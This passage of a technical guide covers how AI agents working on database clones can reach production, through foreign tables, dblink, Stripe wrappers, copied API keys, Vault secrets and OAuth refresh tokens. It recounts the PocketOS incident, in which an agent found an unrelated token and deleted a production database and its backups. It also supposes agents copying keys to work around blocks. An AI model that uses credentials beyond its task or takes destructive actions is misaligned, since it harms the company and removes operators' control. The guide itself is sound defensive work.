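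Committing can leave the clone and the warehouse inconsistent. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, postgres_fdw doesn't support two-phase commit, a method in which every database confirms that it can commit before any of them does. It commits in the warehouse just before the clone commits. If the clone crashes between the two commits, it loses its part of the change while the warehouse keeps the rest. With two remote databases, the first can commit and the second can fail. The agent then gets an error and may report that nothing changed.

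### dblink leaves the transaction to the caller

dblink is an older extension that lets SQL code open a connection and send commands over it. PostgreSQL's *dblink_exec* explains that this function runs any remote statement that doesn't return rows. The caller can name a connection that is already open or supply the details for a new one, which lasts only for that command:

```sql
begin;
select dblink_exec(
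  'host=warehouse.shop.example dbname=stock user=shop_writer password=example',
  'update reservations set status = ''expired''');
rollback;
```

After this rollback, the reservations are still expired. dblink doesn't connect the remote transaction to the local one, so the warehouse committed the update as soon as the update finished. Some developers use dblink for this reason, for example to write a log entry that remains when the main transaction fails.

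A dblink caller can control the remote transaction by sending `BEGIN`, the update and then `COMMIT` or `ROLLBACK` over one named connection. An agent that calls an existing function can't tell whether the function does this without reading its code. Before relying on rollback, the agent should search the database's functions for dblink calls, which a list of foreign tables won't include.

### Stripe customers as table rows

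Supabase's *Stripe* describes a foreign data wrapper in Supabase Wrappers that presents 24 kinds of Stripe object as tables. Three of them accept inserts, updates and deletes: customers, products and subscriptions (recurring payments, not PostgreSQL replication subscriptions). Charges, refunds and payouts are read-only.

An agent therefore can't charge a card by adding a row to the charges table. It can still cause a charge by adding a subscription, because Stripe normally tries to collect the first payment immediately if the customer has a saved card.

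Supabase's setup for this wrapper has no user mapping. The foreign server's options contain either the Stripe API key in plain text or the ID or name of a key in Supabase's encrypted store. Both methods still work in a copy made by a full restore.

Suppose an agent wants a test customer and runs this on the clone:

```sql
insert into stripe.customers (email, name)
values ('test@test.com', 'Test customer');
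```

The wrapper turns the row into an API request, and Stripe creates the customer in the shop's real account. This is a nuisance, but the shop can delete the customer afterwards.

Deleting a real customer is much worse. An agent asked to remove duplicates might run `delete from stripe.customers where id = 'cus_123'`, assuming the row is part of the clone. Stripe's *Delete a customer* says that the deletion is permanent, immediately cancels the customer's active subscriptions and removes their card details. The shop loses the recurring payments until the customer signs up again and re-enters a card. Production still has the old customer ID but can't use it for a new subscription.

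A rollback probably wouldn't reverse any of this. An old README for Supabase Wrappers lists functions for inserting, updating and deleting but none for commit or rollback, though the list is incomplete, so such functions may exist. Even a wrapper that could respond to a rollback couldn't restore the deleted customer, because Stripe offers no way to do it. If the agent had added a subscription instead, the shop might have to cancel it and refund the payment, and it couldn't issue the refund through the wrapper's read-only table.

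### Foreign tables behind ordinary names

An agent can change a foreign table without naming it. Suppose a view called `open_holds` selects the held rows from the foreign table `reservations`. PostgreSQL lets users update a simple view like this and applies the change to the underlying table, so an update to `open_holds` changes the warehouse's table.

A view over a foreign table can give an agent access that its own account lacks. PostgreSQL normally connects to the remote server with the user mapping of the view's owner, so removing only the agent's mapping doesn't stop updates made through the view. The same applies to a trigger function that runs with its owner's rights. If such a trigger on the orders table adds reservations to a foreign table, an agent that creates 500 test orders in the clone may reserve 500 real products.

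A table's partitions can also be foreign tables. To save space, the shop might move old orders to an archive server and attach them to the `orders` table as a foreign partition. Queries on `orders` still return every order. But when the agent changes 40,000 old orders from "sent" to "shipped", many of those rows may be on the archive server, which production also uses.

This query lists every foreign table in the current database:

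```sql
select f.ftrelid::regclass as foreign_table, s.srvname
from pg_foreign_table f
join pg_foreign_server s on s.oid = f.ftserver;
```

`EXPLAIN VERBOSE` shows whether a statement reaches one of these tables through a view or partition. It doesn't show what a trigger would do, because PostgreSQL runs triggers only when it executes the statement.

### Migrations that change the definition or the data

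`DROP FOREIGN TABLE reservations` removes only the clone's definition of the table. The warehouse keeps its table and all its rows, so a migration that drops and recreates a foreign table is safe for the remote data. Dropping the foreign server is also a local change, unlike `DROP SUBSCRIPTION`, which can remove a replication slot on the publisher.

`DELETE FROM reservations` and `TRUNCATE reservations`, by contrast, remove the warehouse's rows. An agent might include either in a migration that empties a table and refills it in a new format, which would be reasonable on a local table in a disposable clone.

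postgres_fdw matches columns by name, so if a migration renames a foreign table's `status` column to `state` on the clone, queries that use the column fail unless the migration also records its remote name. Recreating a foreign table also removes its protective options unless the migration sets them again. For example, a table that an administrator had made read-only would accept writes again.

### Queries that only read

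Reading a foreign table puts load on the remote system. If an agent filters a foreign table with a function that PostgreSQL can't send to the remote server, the clone fetches every row that matches the other conditions and applies the function locally. On a table with 200 million rows, this could slow the warehouse's database considerably. Running `ANALYZE` on a foreign table also reads from the remote table, although postgres_fdw normally fetches only a sample.

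If an agent reads a foreign table and leaves its transaction open, postgres_fdw keeps the remote transaction open too, with a fixed view of the data. Until the remote transaction ends, the warehouse's server can't remove old row versions that it might still need, so a busy table can grow.

Reads from a web service can use up a rate limit that clones share with production. Stripe says that a live account can make up to 100 read requests and 100 write requests per second. It returns lists in pages of at most 100 objects, so reading 200,000 customers takes at least 2,000 requests. If 20 clones each send five read requests per second, together they reach the limit. Production's own reads, such as checking a payment's status, may then fail. Stripe's *Rate limits* also lists some lower limits, such as 20 reads per second for files, which four such clones would reach.

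Supabase advises customers to limit the number of records in each Stripe query, but this doesn't help with queries that run during cloning. A materialized view stores the result of a query, and a logical restore normally fills the view by running that query again. If the query uses a Stripe table, the restore has to contact Stripe. Supabase warns that such a restore can fail, and recommends keeping foreign tables out of materialized views unless the database has physical backups.

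A `SELECT` can change remote data if the foreign table points to a view that calls a function with side effects. In PostgreSQL 18 and earlier, marking the local transaction `READ ONLY` doesn't prevent this, because postgres_fdw opens the remote transaction in read-write mode. Fujita (2026), in *postgres_fdw*, changed it to use the local transaction's mode. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) list this change as an incompatibility in version 19, since some applications may depend on the old behavior. A remote login trigger can still write in version 19. Fujita suggests dblink to anyone who needs to write from a read-only transaction.

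### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on whether the agent needs the remote data and whether it can change the clone's foreign servers and user mappings. An ordinary account can't alter a foreign server it doesn't own, but agents that run migrations often log in as the owner, and a superuser can alter everything.

| Remedy | Can the agent still read? | What it misses | Does it hold if the agent can alter servers and mappings? |
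|---|---|---|---|
| Set `updatable` and `truncatable` to false | Yes | dblink and the Stripe wrapper | No |
| Drop the user mappings | No | dblink calls with their own login and the Stripe wrapper | Only if the agent has no other way to log in |
| Point the server to a stand-in | Yes, but only the stand-in's data | dblink calls with their own address | Only if production's login is gone from the clone |
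| Use a read-only remote account | Yes | Load from reads | Yes, if no login with write access remains |

The first remedy takes one command:

```sql
alter server warehouse
  options (add updatable 'false', add truncatable 'false');
```

Both options are necessary because `updatable` covers inserts, updates and deletes but not `TRUNCATE`. An option set on a foreign table overrides the same option on the server, so the administrator has to check the individual tables too. Setting them to false protects against accidents, but an agent that gets the resulting error can set them back to true.

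These options belong to postgres_fdw. Supabase's writable Stripe tables instead have an option called `rowid_column`. Supabase's similar wrapper for Paddle, another billing service, requires this option for modifying data, according to its guide. Removing it should make a Stripe table read-only, but a team should try this with a Stripe test key first.

Dropping the user mappings stops reads and writes through postgres_fdw. The administrator has to drop every account's mapping, including any for `PUBLIC`, because views can use their owners' mappings. PostgreSQL also closes the existing connections, but if a transaction is using one, it waits until that transaction ends. An agent with enough rights can recreate a mapping if it finds the password in a migration file or a dblink call.

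The agent may not need to find a password, because recent versions of postgres_fdw can log in with the hashed secret of the account using the clone instead of a password stored in the mapping. This works when the account has the same secret on both servers. A physical copy has the same secrets as production, so a link back to production could work as soon as the agent recreates the mapping. Giving the account a new password on the clone closes this route because the secrets no longer match.

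A stand-in is the best choice when the agent needs to test writes. For the warehouse, it could be a small database with the same tables and invented reservations. The administrator changes the foreign server's address and replaces the user mapping with a login that works only on the stand-in. With the old mapping, the agent could reconnect to the warehouse by changing the address back. For Stripe, the team can use a test key or point the wrapper's `api_url` option at a program that imitates Stripe. The team should also remove the live key from the clone.

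If the agent needs current data, the most reliable option is an account on the remote warehouse that can only select from the necessary tables. The warehouse's administrator creates the account, and the clone's mappings use it. The warehouse's server enforces the restriction, so even a superuser on the clone can't lift it. The account also shouldn't be able to run remote functions that write with their owners' rights.

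The team can test the restriction from the agent's account with an update that matches no rows:

```sql
update reservations set status = 'held' where id = -1;
```

The warehouse should reject this with a permission error. If the clone reports `UPDATE 0` instead, the login can still change the warehouse's data.

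## API keys and tokens stored in the copied data

A clone of the shop's database contains the warehouse's working password and may also contain the email service's key, a live Stripe key and the token that connects the shop to its accounting software. Most services accept a credential from any computer that presents it, so an agent that reads one on the clone can use it without going through the database again.

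### Where the credentials are

In PostgreSQL, any account that can connect can normally read the text of every function and the arguments of every trigger. So if the Supabase dashboard has added the project's secret key to a webhook's headers, even an account with no rights to the shop's tables can read it. The same account can also read the options of foreign servers, including any Stripe key entered there in plain text.

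Stored logins have more protection. PostgreSQL hides subscription connection strings from ordinary accounts. It shows a user mapping's password to superusers, and to the mapped account if it has the right to use the foreign server. An agent that logs in as the shop's `app` account may therefore be able to read the warehouse password.

| Location | Who can normally read it | Does encryption help on the clone? |
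|---|---|---|
| Application tables | Accounts with the right to read the table | Only if the application encrypts the value and the agent can't get the key |
| Function text and trigger arguments | Every account | No, they are plain text |
| Foreign server options | Every account | No, unless they only refer to a key in Vault |
| pg_cron commands | The account that created the job, and superusers | No |
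| Subscription connection strings | Superusers | No |
| User mappings | Superusers and often the mapped account | No |
| Supabase Vault | Accounts with access to the decrypted view | Not if the clone has the root key |

Many applications encrypt customers' tokens before saving them and keep the encryption key in their own settings, so the tokens can't be read from a database clone alone. But if a preview environment has the same key, an agent that can run the application's code there can use that code to decrypt and print a token.

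Removing a key from a job or function can also leave older copies behind. pg_cron logs the command of each run in `cron.job_run_details`, so a key removed from a job last month may still be there. Supabase can build a branch from a project's migration history, so the history contains the migrations' SQL. If one migration put a key in a function, the key stays in the history even after a later migration removes it from the function.

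Server logs can contain credentials too, and pg_basebackup copies any logs in the data directory. *Do not log subscription conninfo* (Davis, 2026) removed a debugging message that wrote subscription connection details to the log. The fix applies to all versions back to 14, but it doesn't remove those details from existing logs.

This query finds functions and triggers that probably contain a credential:

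```sql
select oid::regprocedure::text as found_in
from pg_proc
where prosrc ~* 'sk_live_|bearer |password'
union all
select tgname || ' on ' || tgrelid::regclass::text
from pg_trigger
where pg_get_triggerdef(oid) ~* 'sk_live_|bearer |password';
```

Live Stripe keys often begin with `sk_live_`, but many services issue keys with no recognizable prefix. The team should also search for the names and prefixes it uses, and separately check application tables for columns with names such as `token` or `secret`.

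### Supabase Vault and its root key

Supabase's *Vault* describes an encrypted store that keeps secrets in the table `vault.secrets`. The view `vault.decrypted_secrets` decrypts them when someone queries it. Supabase keeps the project's root key outside the database, so someone who steals a backup file gets the secrets only in encrypted form.

A running clone is different from a stolen file because Supabase may give it the root key. An agent can then read every secret with one query:

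```sql
select name, decrypted_secret from vault.decrypted_secrets;
```

Supabase warns that anyone with access to Vault's decrypted view can read the secrets in it. Supabase's main `postgres` account, which migrations normally use, has that access. An agent with that account's login can therefore read secrets stored in Vault just as it could read them in a plain-text table.

A restore to a new project copies the key, but a logical restore leaves the new project with a root key of its own. Supabase's *Backup and Restore using the CLI* gives a command that reads the old project's key through an API and writes it to the new project. The operator therefore has three options:

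| | Physical restore | Logical restore without the old key | Logical restore with the old key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the copied secrets readable? | Yes, at once | No | Yes, after the operator moves the key |
| What happens to functions that use them? | They contact the live services | They fail until someone adds test secrets | They contact the live services |
| What is it best for? | Quick recovery after a failure | An agent's tests | Recovery when someone wants to inspect the jobs first |

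For an agent's clone, the middle option is usually the best. The operator can delete the unreadable rows and add test secrets under the same names, so that functions find them without any change to their code:

```sql
delete from vault.secrets;
select vault.create_secret('example-test-key', 'stripe_key');
```

The same commands work after a physical restore, though copied jobs may already have used the live secrets by then. The commands don't change encrypted columns in other tables. Those columns stay readable after a physical restore because the clone has the root key. After a logical restore without the old key, they are unreadable too.

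Once the test secrets are in place, nobody should move the old root key to the clone. Supabase warns that overwriting a root key makes data encrypted under a different key inaccessible, so the test secrets would stop working. Any live secrets left in the clone would also become readable.

An agent that sees a decryption error might copy production's key to the clone, because it can find the command for this in Supabase's documentation. The command needs a personal access token, which the agent may find if it runs on a computer where a developer has logged in to Supabase's command-line tool. A team that relies on the clone's secrets being unreadable therefore has to keep this token away from the agent.

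In disaster recovery, however, the company needs its secrets back. Supabase's API returns the encryption key only while the old project is active, so an operator who pauses or deletes that project before fetching the key can no longer decrypt the secrets in the backup.

Supabase's branches also get the parent's root key. A branch without data has no copied secrets for the key to decrypt, but Supabase includes "vault secrets" in the deployment step that applies migrations to a branch, so the branch's Vault is worth checking even when its tables are empty.

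### Keys used through the agent's own tools

Suppose the shop blocks all traffic leaving its clone and asks an agent to fix a function that sends refunds to Stripe. The agent runs the function, and the request times out. To check whether the key or the network is the problem, the agent copies the Stripe key from the function's source code and sends the same request with `curl`. The agent's shell runs on a developer's laptop with internet access, so the request reaches Stripe and refunds a real customer.

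The block on the clone's network worked, but the agent sent the request through the shell. A browser or an HTTP tool would have had the same effect. Disabling triggers or revoking the right to run pg_net's functions wouldn't have helped, because the database didn't send the request. A read-only account is enough to get the key, and rolling back the transaction doesn't remove it from the agent's conversation.

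A team can also restrict the agent's network access, for example by sending all its traffic through a proxy that allows only approved addresses. This is harder than restricting the clone, since an agent often needs to download software packages and read documentation. The restriction also has to cover every tool the agent uses, and a browser tool may run on another company's servers, where the team's proxy has no effect.

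Network rules also don't keep the key private. If the agent uses a hosted language model, its query results normally go to the model's provider, and the agent's software may log them. The simplest precaution is to make sure the clone has no live keys when the agent connects.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent working in a staging environment used a stray token to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The token came from a file rather than a database clone, but the agent used it through its own shell, as it could have used a token from a clone.

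PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task on staging, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage for a database. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used `curl` to send a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Crane says the request deleted the production volume and its backups in nine seconds.

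Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's API carried out the agent's request because the token was valid.

The two accounts differ on what tokens Railway offered. Crane had created his token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says the token had access to everything in the account, but that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The tokens he lists include no ordinary token limited to one operation, such as managing domains, so Crane seems to be right on that point. A token limited to the staging environment would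 probably have prevented the deletion.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out API deletion requests, which gives customers time to restore a deleted volume. A similar delay wouldn't be practical for most emails or payments.

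Crane also published the agent's explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. A language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to its actions. Crane's broader argument doesn't depend on that explanation, though. He argues that written rules are only advisory for an agent, so the service that receives a request has to enforce the limits.

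### Refresh tokens that work only once

A clone can also disconnect production from a service even if the agent makes no mistake. OAuth is a standard that lets one application access a user's account in another without the user's password. The application gets an access token, which usually expires within hours, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token. Applications often save both in their database.

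Some services replace the refresh token each time an application uses it, which helps them detect stolen tokens. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the standard's security guide, explains that if a thief and the real application both use the same refresh token, one of them will present a token that the service has already replaced. The service can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the current token, and the user has to approve the connection again. The same thing happens when production and a clone both use a copied refresh token, because the service can't distinguish this from theft.

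Suppose the shop sends its sales to an accounting service every night at 02:00. Someone clones the database in the afternoon and starts the application on the clone:

| Time | Event | Production has | Clone has | Service accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Someone copies production | Token A | Token A | Token A |
| 14:10 | The clone's application refreshes the connection | Token A | Token B | Token B |
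| 02:00 | Production tries to refresh with token A | Token A | Token B | Neither, if it treats reuse as theft |

The agent may have only opened a page that shows accounting data. The application automatically refreshed its connection and saved token B in the clone, leaving production with a token that no longer works.

Production can lose its connection even if it refreshes first. If the clone comes from last week's backup, production has already replaced token A several times. When the clone presents token A, a service that follows the guide treats the reuse as theft and revokes the token production is using.

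Services differ in how strictly they treat old refresh tokens. The accounting software company Xero replaces the token at each refresh but accepts the old one for another 30 minutes, according to its developer documentation. This grace period is meant for applications that didn't receive the reply. It may also protect a production system that refreshes every few minutes, but it doesn't help the shop, which next connects almost 12 hours later.

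The damage is greater for a company whose customers connect their own accounts. If a worker on the clone refreshes 2,000 customers' connections overnight, production could lose all of them, and each customer would have to log in and approve the connection again.

The team can prevent this by deleting the refresh tokens from the clone before starting the application. It should use SQL rather than the application's "Disconnect" button, which may also revoke production's connection. Giving the preview environment its own OAuth client secret, the password that identifies an application to the service, should also work. Services normally accept a server application's refresh token only with the client secret of the application that received it.

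### Credentials that are safer on a clone

Each of these remedies limits what an agent can do with a key it finds, even if it uses the key from its own shell:

| Remedy | What happens if the agent uses a key it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test-mode keys | The service changes only test data | Copied customer IDs don't exist there |
| Secrets kept outside the database | The clone has no key to find | The agent may find one in a file |
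| Keys limited to the clone's environment | The service rejects changes to production | Production's own keys still have to be removed |
| Short-lived tokens | The request fails once the token expires | A fresh clone has tokens that still work |

Test-mode keys are the best choice for testing payments, because the agent can complete a purchase without moving money. The main difficulty is that the clone's customer records contain IDs from the shop's live Stripe account. Those customers don't exist in Stripe's test environment, so a request to charge one of them fails. The team can create 50 test customers in Stripe and put their IDs in 50 of the clone's customer rows, which is enough for most tests. If someone later resets the clone to production's current data, the live keys return and the team has to replace those keys again.

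No method of copying a database can include secrets kept outside it. An application can read its keys from environment variables, which are settings that the host passes to a program when it starts. Environment variables suit application code better than triggers, which run inside the database and need some way to get the key. Keeping a key outside the database protects it only if the agent can't read where it is stored. An agent in the same environment can print the variables with one command, and PocketOS's token was also outside the database.

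Attackers can also steal these variables from the hosts that store them. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October attack on Railway in which an intruder obtained and decrypted some customers' variables. The attack affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Moving a secret out of the database reduces the risk from clones, but the secret still needs narrow permissions.

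Keys limited to one environment give the clone access only to its own services. Each Supabase branch has its own API credentials, and a project restored from a backup doesn't get the original project's API keys. But if a copied webhook still contains production's secret key, that key still works on production.

Some services, including Stripe, instead let customers restrict a live key to certain IP addresses. If the shop allows only its production server's address, a copied key fails on both the clone and the developer's laptop. The restriction won't block the clone if it shares production's outgoing address, as a Neon branch may.

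A physical copy of a database keeps its account passwords, so an agent's login for the clone may also work on production if the agent changes the host name. Setting new passwords on the clone prevents this.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from old copies. If a token lasts an hour, a clone restored from last night's backup contains only an expired one, but a clone made a minute ago may contain one that works for almost the full hour. Short lifetimes don't help if the clone also contains a refresh token or another credential that can get a new access token. For agents that manage hosting, Railway offers a server that issues short-lived tokens after a user logs in through a browser, so no token has to stay in a file.

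### Replacing production's keys after cloning

A team can also leave the clone unchanged and rotate the production keys, issuing new ones and revoking the old ones, so that the clone contains only revoked keys. This also works for keys that nobody found on the clone and for copies in the agent's logs. The team has to finish the rotation before the agent gets access and keep the new keys off the clone.

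Rotating a key works only if the team revokes the old one. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warns customers of Prisma Postgres, another database host, that creating a new connection string doesn't disable the old one. Each string gives access to the whole database and can't be made read-only, so a forgotten string in a clone remains a serious risk.

Replacing a key can also interrupt production. The team has to give the new key to every program that uses the old one before revoking the old key, and any program they overlook will fail. According to Vercel's *How to rotate the Supabase service role key*, a team replacing the key that signs users' access tokens has to wait for the tokens' lifetime plus about 15 minutes before revoking the old signing key, or about 75 minutes if tokens last an hour. Supabase also limits most changes to signing keys to about one every five minutes.

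Older Supabase projects may need more preparation because their public and secret API keys are both signed with one legacy secret. Supabase requires the team to disable both keys before revoking that secret, so any website or app that still uses the public key has to switch to another key first. The team can change the legacy secret instead, but this signs users out. The database password has a separate procedure.

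Rotating the copied keys is acceptable for a single clone or after an accident, but it isn't practical for a team that gives agents 20 clones a day. Each new clone copies whatever keys production is using at the time, so if the database contains keys for five services, the team would have to make 100 rotations a day.

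## Products that switch off external actions when data is copied

A team that makes 20 clones a day needs to clean them automatically. Some products do part of this by switching off emails, scheduled jobs or messages when someone copies their data. Odoo, whose business software runs on PostgreSQL, calls this neutralizing a database. Neutralizing any clone means switching off, removing or redirecting whatever in it could affect anything outside it.

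### Odoo's neutralize scripts

Odoo's software handles sales, accounting and stock, so a working copy of an Odoo database can email customers, charge cards and book deliveries. According to Odoo's *Neutralized database*, neutralizing a copy lets people run tests without setting off automatic processes like these. Neutralizing also adds a red banner at the top of the screen to show people that they are not in the live system.

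Odoo consists of modules, for example one for mail and one for each payment provider. The `odoo neutralize` command runs the SQL file `data/neutralize.sql` from every installed module that has one. *Copying Production Odoo to Staging Without Emailing Your Customers* (Apengu, 2026) describes the base module's script, which deactivates every scheduled action except a routine cleanup, replaces webhook addresses with a dummy text, and records that the database is neutralized. The script also deactivates all mail servers and adds a fake one so that sending fails. If the database had no active mail server, Odoo would fall back on any server specified in its start-up command.

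Other modules add their own changes. In Odoo's mail module, *neutralize.sql* stops the copy from collecting incoming mail. Coopdevs' *Archiving Mail Servers* warns that production loses the mail a test copy collects. For one payment provider, *neutralize.sql* erases the merchant's credentials, so an agent can't find them in the copy. Odoo also erases users' Microsoft calendar tokens, including the refresh tokens. It does this with SQL, so production's connection keeps working.

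The scripts leave some harmless features on. Odoo deactivates delivery carriers run by outside companies but keeps delivery methods with a fixed or rule-based price, so an agent can still complete a test order.

### Modules without a script

Apengu counts 76 of these scripts in Odoo's free edition and reports more in the paid one. But if a module has no script, Odoo skips it without a warning and still logs "Neutralization finished". Apengu writes for Skysize, which sells Odoo hosting that neutralizes staging copies automatically, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. His claims rest on Odoo's code, though, and he admits that Skysize doesn't write scripts for its customers' own modules either.

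Suppose the shop uses Odoo and has written a module that notifies the warehouse of every change to an order. The module uses an automated action, which is code that Odoo runs when someone saves a record. Apengu points out that neutralizing leaves such actions on. If an agent changes 40,000 orders through Odoo on a neutralized copy, the warehouse gets 40,000 notifications.

The agent might make the change in Odoo's shell, which lets people run commands on the database. According to Odoo's *Command-line interface (CLI)*, the shell rolls back all changes on exit unless someone commits them, but the warehouse would already have received the calls. If the agent changed the orders with plain SQL instead, the action wouldn't run, because only Odoo's application starts it.

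The shop's developers can cover their module by adding a `neutralize.sql` file to it, as a user found in *Extending the DB neutralization process in Odoo.sh*. Apengu recommends that the script both switch the module off and replace its credentials, because a developer may later switch it back on for testing. An agent might also switch it back on. The script needs testing too, since an error in one module's file stops the whole run. With the `--stdout` option, the command prints the SQL, so the team can compare the modules in the output with those installed.

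### When Odoo neutralizes a copy

Odoo's page on neutralized databases says that every testing database is neutralized, including duplicates and the staging databases on Odoo.sh, Odoo's hosting platform. This seems to apply only to databases that Odoo hosts. On self-hosted servers, neutralizing is an option (`-n`) in the commands that load or duplicate a database. Anyone who restores a database with PostgreSQL's own tools has to run `odoo neutralize` separately.

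Even with `-n`, Odoo neutralizes the copy only after loading the data. According to Odoo's command-line guide, the workers for scheduled actions run on every available database unless the start-up command names one. An Odoo server that is already running might therefore start a scheduled action on the new copy before the neutralization scripts have finished. Naming production's database in that server's start-up command should prevent this.

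### Snowflake suspends whole kinds of object

Snowflake, a cloud service for analyzing large amounts of data, pauses some parts of a clone without a script. Its tasks run SQL on a schedule, much like pg_cron's jobs, and its pipes load new data automatically. InterWorks' *Zero to Snowflake the Nuances of Cloning* (2020) explains that both are paused by default when cloned. QueryPlane's *Snowflake zero copy clone guide* attributes the rule for tasks in a cloned database or schema to Snowflake's documentation.

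Snowflake has since extended this approach to alerts, which check a condition and act when it is true. Clones of a database or schema used to leave out its alerts. According to Snowflake's *Cloning*, clones have included them since a change in 2023, but Snowflake suspends them in the clone. A tester can now see which alerts production has without setting them off.

Snowflake keeps dynamic tables up to date from a query. Until a change in 2025, a clone of an active dynamic table stayed active. According to Snowflake's *Dynamic tables*, Snowflake now suspends the clone and records `CLONED_AUTO_SUSPENDED` as the reason. This probably saves customers money, because they pay for the computing time each refresh uses.

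The recorded reason also helps when someone wants to switch the tables back on. Snowflake's *Clone dynamic tables* explains that tables already suspended before cloning keep their original suspension reason. An administrator can therefore resume only the tables that were active in production. Odoo's base script, by contrast, sets scheduled actions to inactive without recording which ones were active before.

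Suspending a task stops only its scheduled runs. If the task calls a procedure that contacts another service, an agent with the necessary rights can still call that procedure directly.

### SQL Server stops message delivery

Databases in Microsoft's SQL Server can exchange messages through a feature called Service Broker. An arriving message can start a stored procedure, so a copied database with message delivery enabled could process real work a second time. Database Mail, SQL Server's email feature, also depends on Service Broker.

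Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether restoring a database turns off Service Broker message delivery. *RESTORE Statements* states that delivery is off by default during a restore and that the `ENABLE_BROKER` option turns it on at the end. *Managing Service Broker Identities*, written for an older version of SQL Server, states that a restore leaves delivery unchanged. Two user reports support *RESTORE Statements*. Farooq (2012) restored a copy of a sample database next to the original and found delivery off in the copy. Billd, in *Enable Broker option in MS SQL 2016 AAG cluster case 022069*, describes the same result after restoring a backup.

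Farooq's copy also had the same broker identifier as the original. SQL Server uses this identifier to deliver messages to the right database, so two active databases that share one could receive each other's messages. Microsoft's *Migration (Service Broker)* therefore says that only one database on a network should use a given identifier at a time. This is probably why message delivery is initially off in a copy, although Microsoft doesn't explicitly say so.

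The restore option `ENABLE_BROKER` keeps the old identifier and lets waiting messages go out immediately, which suits a database that replaces a lost one. The `NEW_BROKER` option suits a copy because it gives the database a new identifier and deletes its existing conversations. Deleting them has much the same effect as cancelling the copied tasks in the shop's outbox.

SQL Server removes copied replication settings when a user restores a database on another server, unless the user chooses to keep them. PostgreSQL, by contrast, leaves a subscription enabled in a physical copy. SQL Server doesn't disable ordinary triggers or procedures, so these still run on the copy.

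### Discourse and the request for an isolation mode

Discourse, an open-source program for running web forums, turns off outgoing email for everyone except staff after a restore. In *All email disabled after restoring backup?*, a participant explains that emails would otherwise start going out as soon as the restore finished, when an administrator may want to look around first. The developer who repaired the feature in 2019 chose to keep email on for staff.

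In *When restoring a backup, the 'disable email' will be set to non-staff*, a user reported the feature as a bug after it was repaired. A developer replied that the feature was old but had been broken for as long as he could remember. Another user called it "fantastic" because he rarely wanted a restored forum to start sending mail immediately. Administrators who do want this can restore from the command line with `--disable_emails=false`.

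Some users wanted Discourse to go further, with an "isolation mode" that would stop every lasting external action. A restored forum can still call webhooks, and it can collect incoming mail from production's mailbox and delete it from the mail server. In *Disabling email on backup restore*, a developer offers a short plugin that turns off webhooks and mail collection as part of the restore. Another user published an extended version that also turns off all email and requires visitors to log in.

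The developers didn't build this into Discourse because it had no way to tell administrators what a restore had switched off, or to let them easily switch everything back on. The confusion caused by email alone supports this concern. *After restoring backup, make it easier to enable email again* (chapoi, 2026) was still responding to the problem in February 2026, and the forum lists five related threads from earlier years. But the concern is a reason to add a clear notice and an "enable all" button, and without them a restored copy keeps its webhooks.

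Confluence, a program for company wikis, has a start-up argument that stops automated emails but not test emails sent by hand, according to Atlassian's *How to disable mail servers in Confluence*. Because the argument isn't stored in the database, replacing the clone's data doesn't remove it. This is useful for a site like Ubuntu's Launchpad, whose test version gets a fresh copy of production data every week, according to Launchpad's *Staging*.

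### How the products compare

| Product | Is it off before the copy first starts? | Is this the default? | Does it cover custom code? | How does someone switch it back on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odoo | Usually, if no running server finds the copy first | On Odoo's hosted test copies, but not on a company's own server | Only modules with their own script | By restoring again without neutralizing, or by repairing each setting |
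| Snowflake | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tasks, alerts and dynamic tables | By resuming the suspended objects |
| SQL Server | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Service Broker messages | With `ENABLE_BROKER` |
| Discourse | Yes | Yes, for email to non-staff | No, webhooks stay on | By changing the email setting |
| Confluence | Yes, if the argument is in place | No | Only for automated email | By removing the argument and restarting |

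In all five products, someone has to deliberately switch the disabled actions back on. No product disables every external action. Odoo covers the most kinds, but its coverage depends on each module's author. Snowflake and SQL Server cover fewer kinds, but they do so regardless of who wrote the code.

### What scripts and hosts can each do

An application's developers can write a script using knowledge that a database host doesn't have. Odoo's developers know which columns contain payment credentials and which scheduled action only cleans up old data. A host can't distinguish a copied access code from other text in a table, or tell whether a row marked "pending" is an email, a card charge or a product waiting for a new photo.

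A script can also prepare a clone for realistic tests. *RFC*, a proposal from Odoo's developer community, suggests using `odoo neutralize` to erase the live credentials and a separate tool to add the new environment's credentials.

However, a script can only change what its author thought of. It can't revoke a key at the service that issued it, and it runs only after the data is in place. A host can act before the database server starts, as Neon does when it removes inherited subscriptions. It can also suspend every scheduled job without knowing what the jobs do, and block network traffic from code nobody has found.

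Hosts don't always use these abilities. Supabase starts copied jobs before a customer can reach the restored project. Neon seems to leave inherited function triggers off, but this doesn't affect pg_cron jobs. A team therefore has to check each route separately, even on one host.

### Recovery needs the opposite default

A company that restores its database after a disaster needs everything to work again. If the shop's server fails overnight and restoring the backup neutralizes the database, the website may take orders all morning without sending confirmations or reserving stock. The staff may not notice, because the website looks normal.

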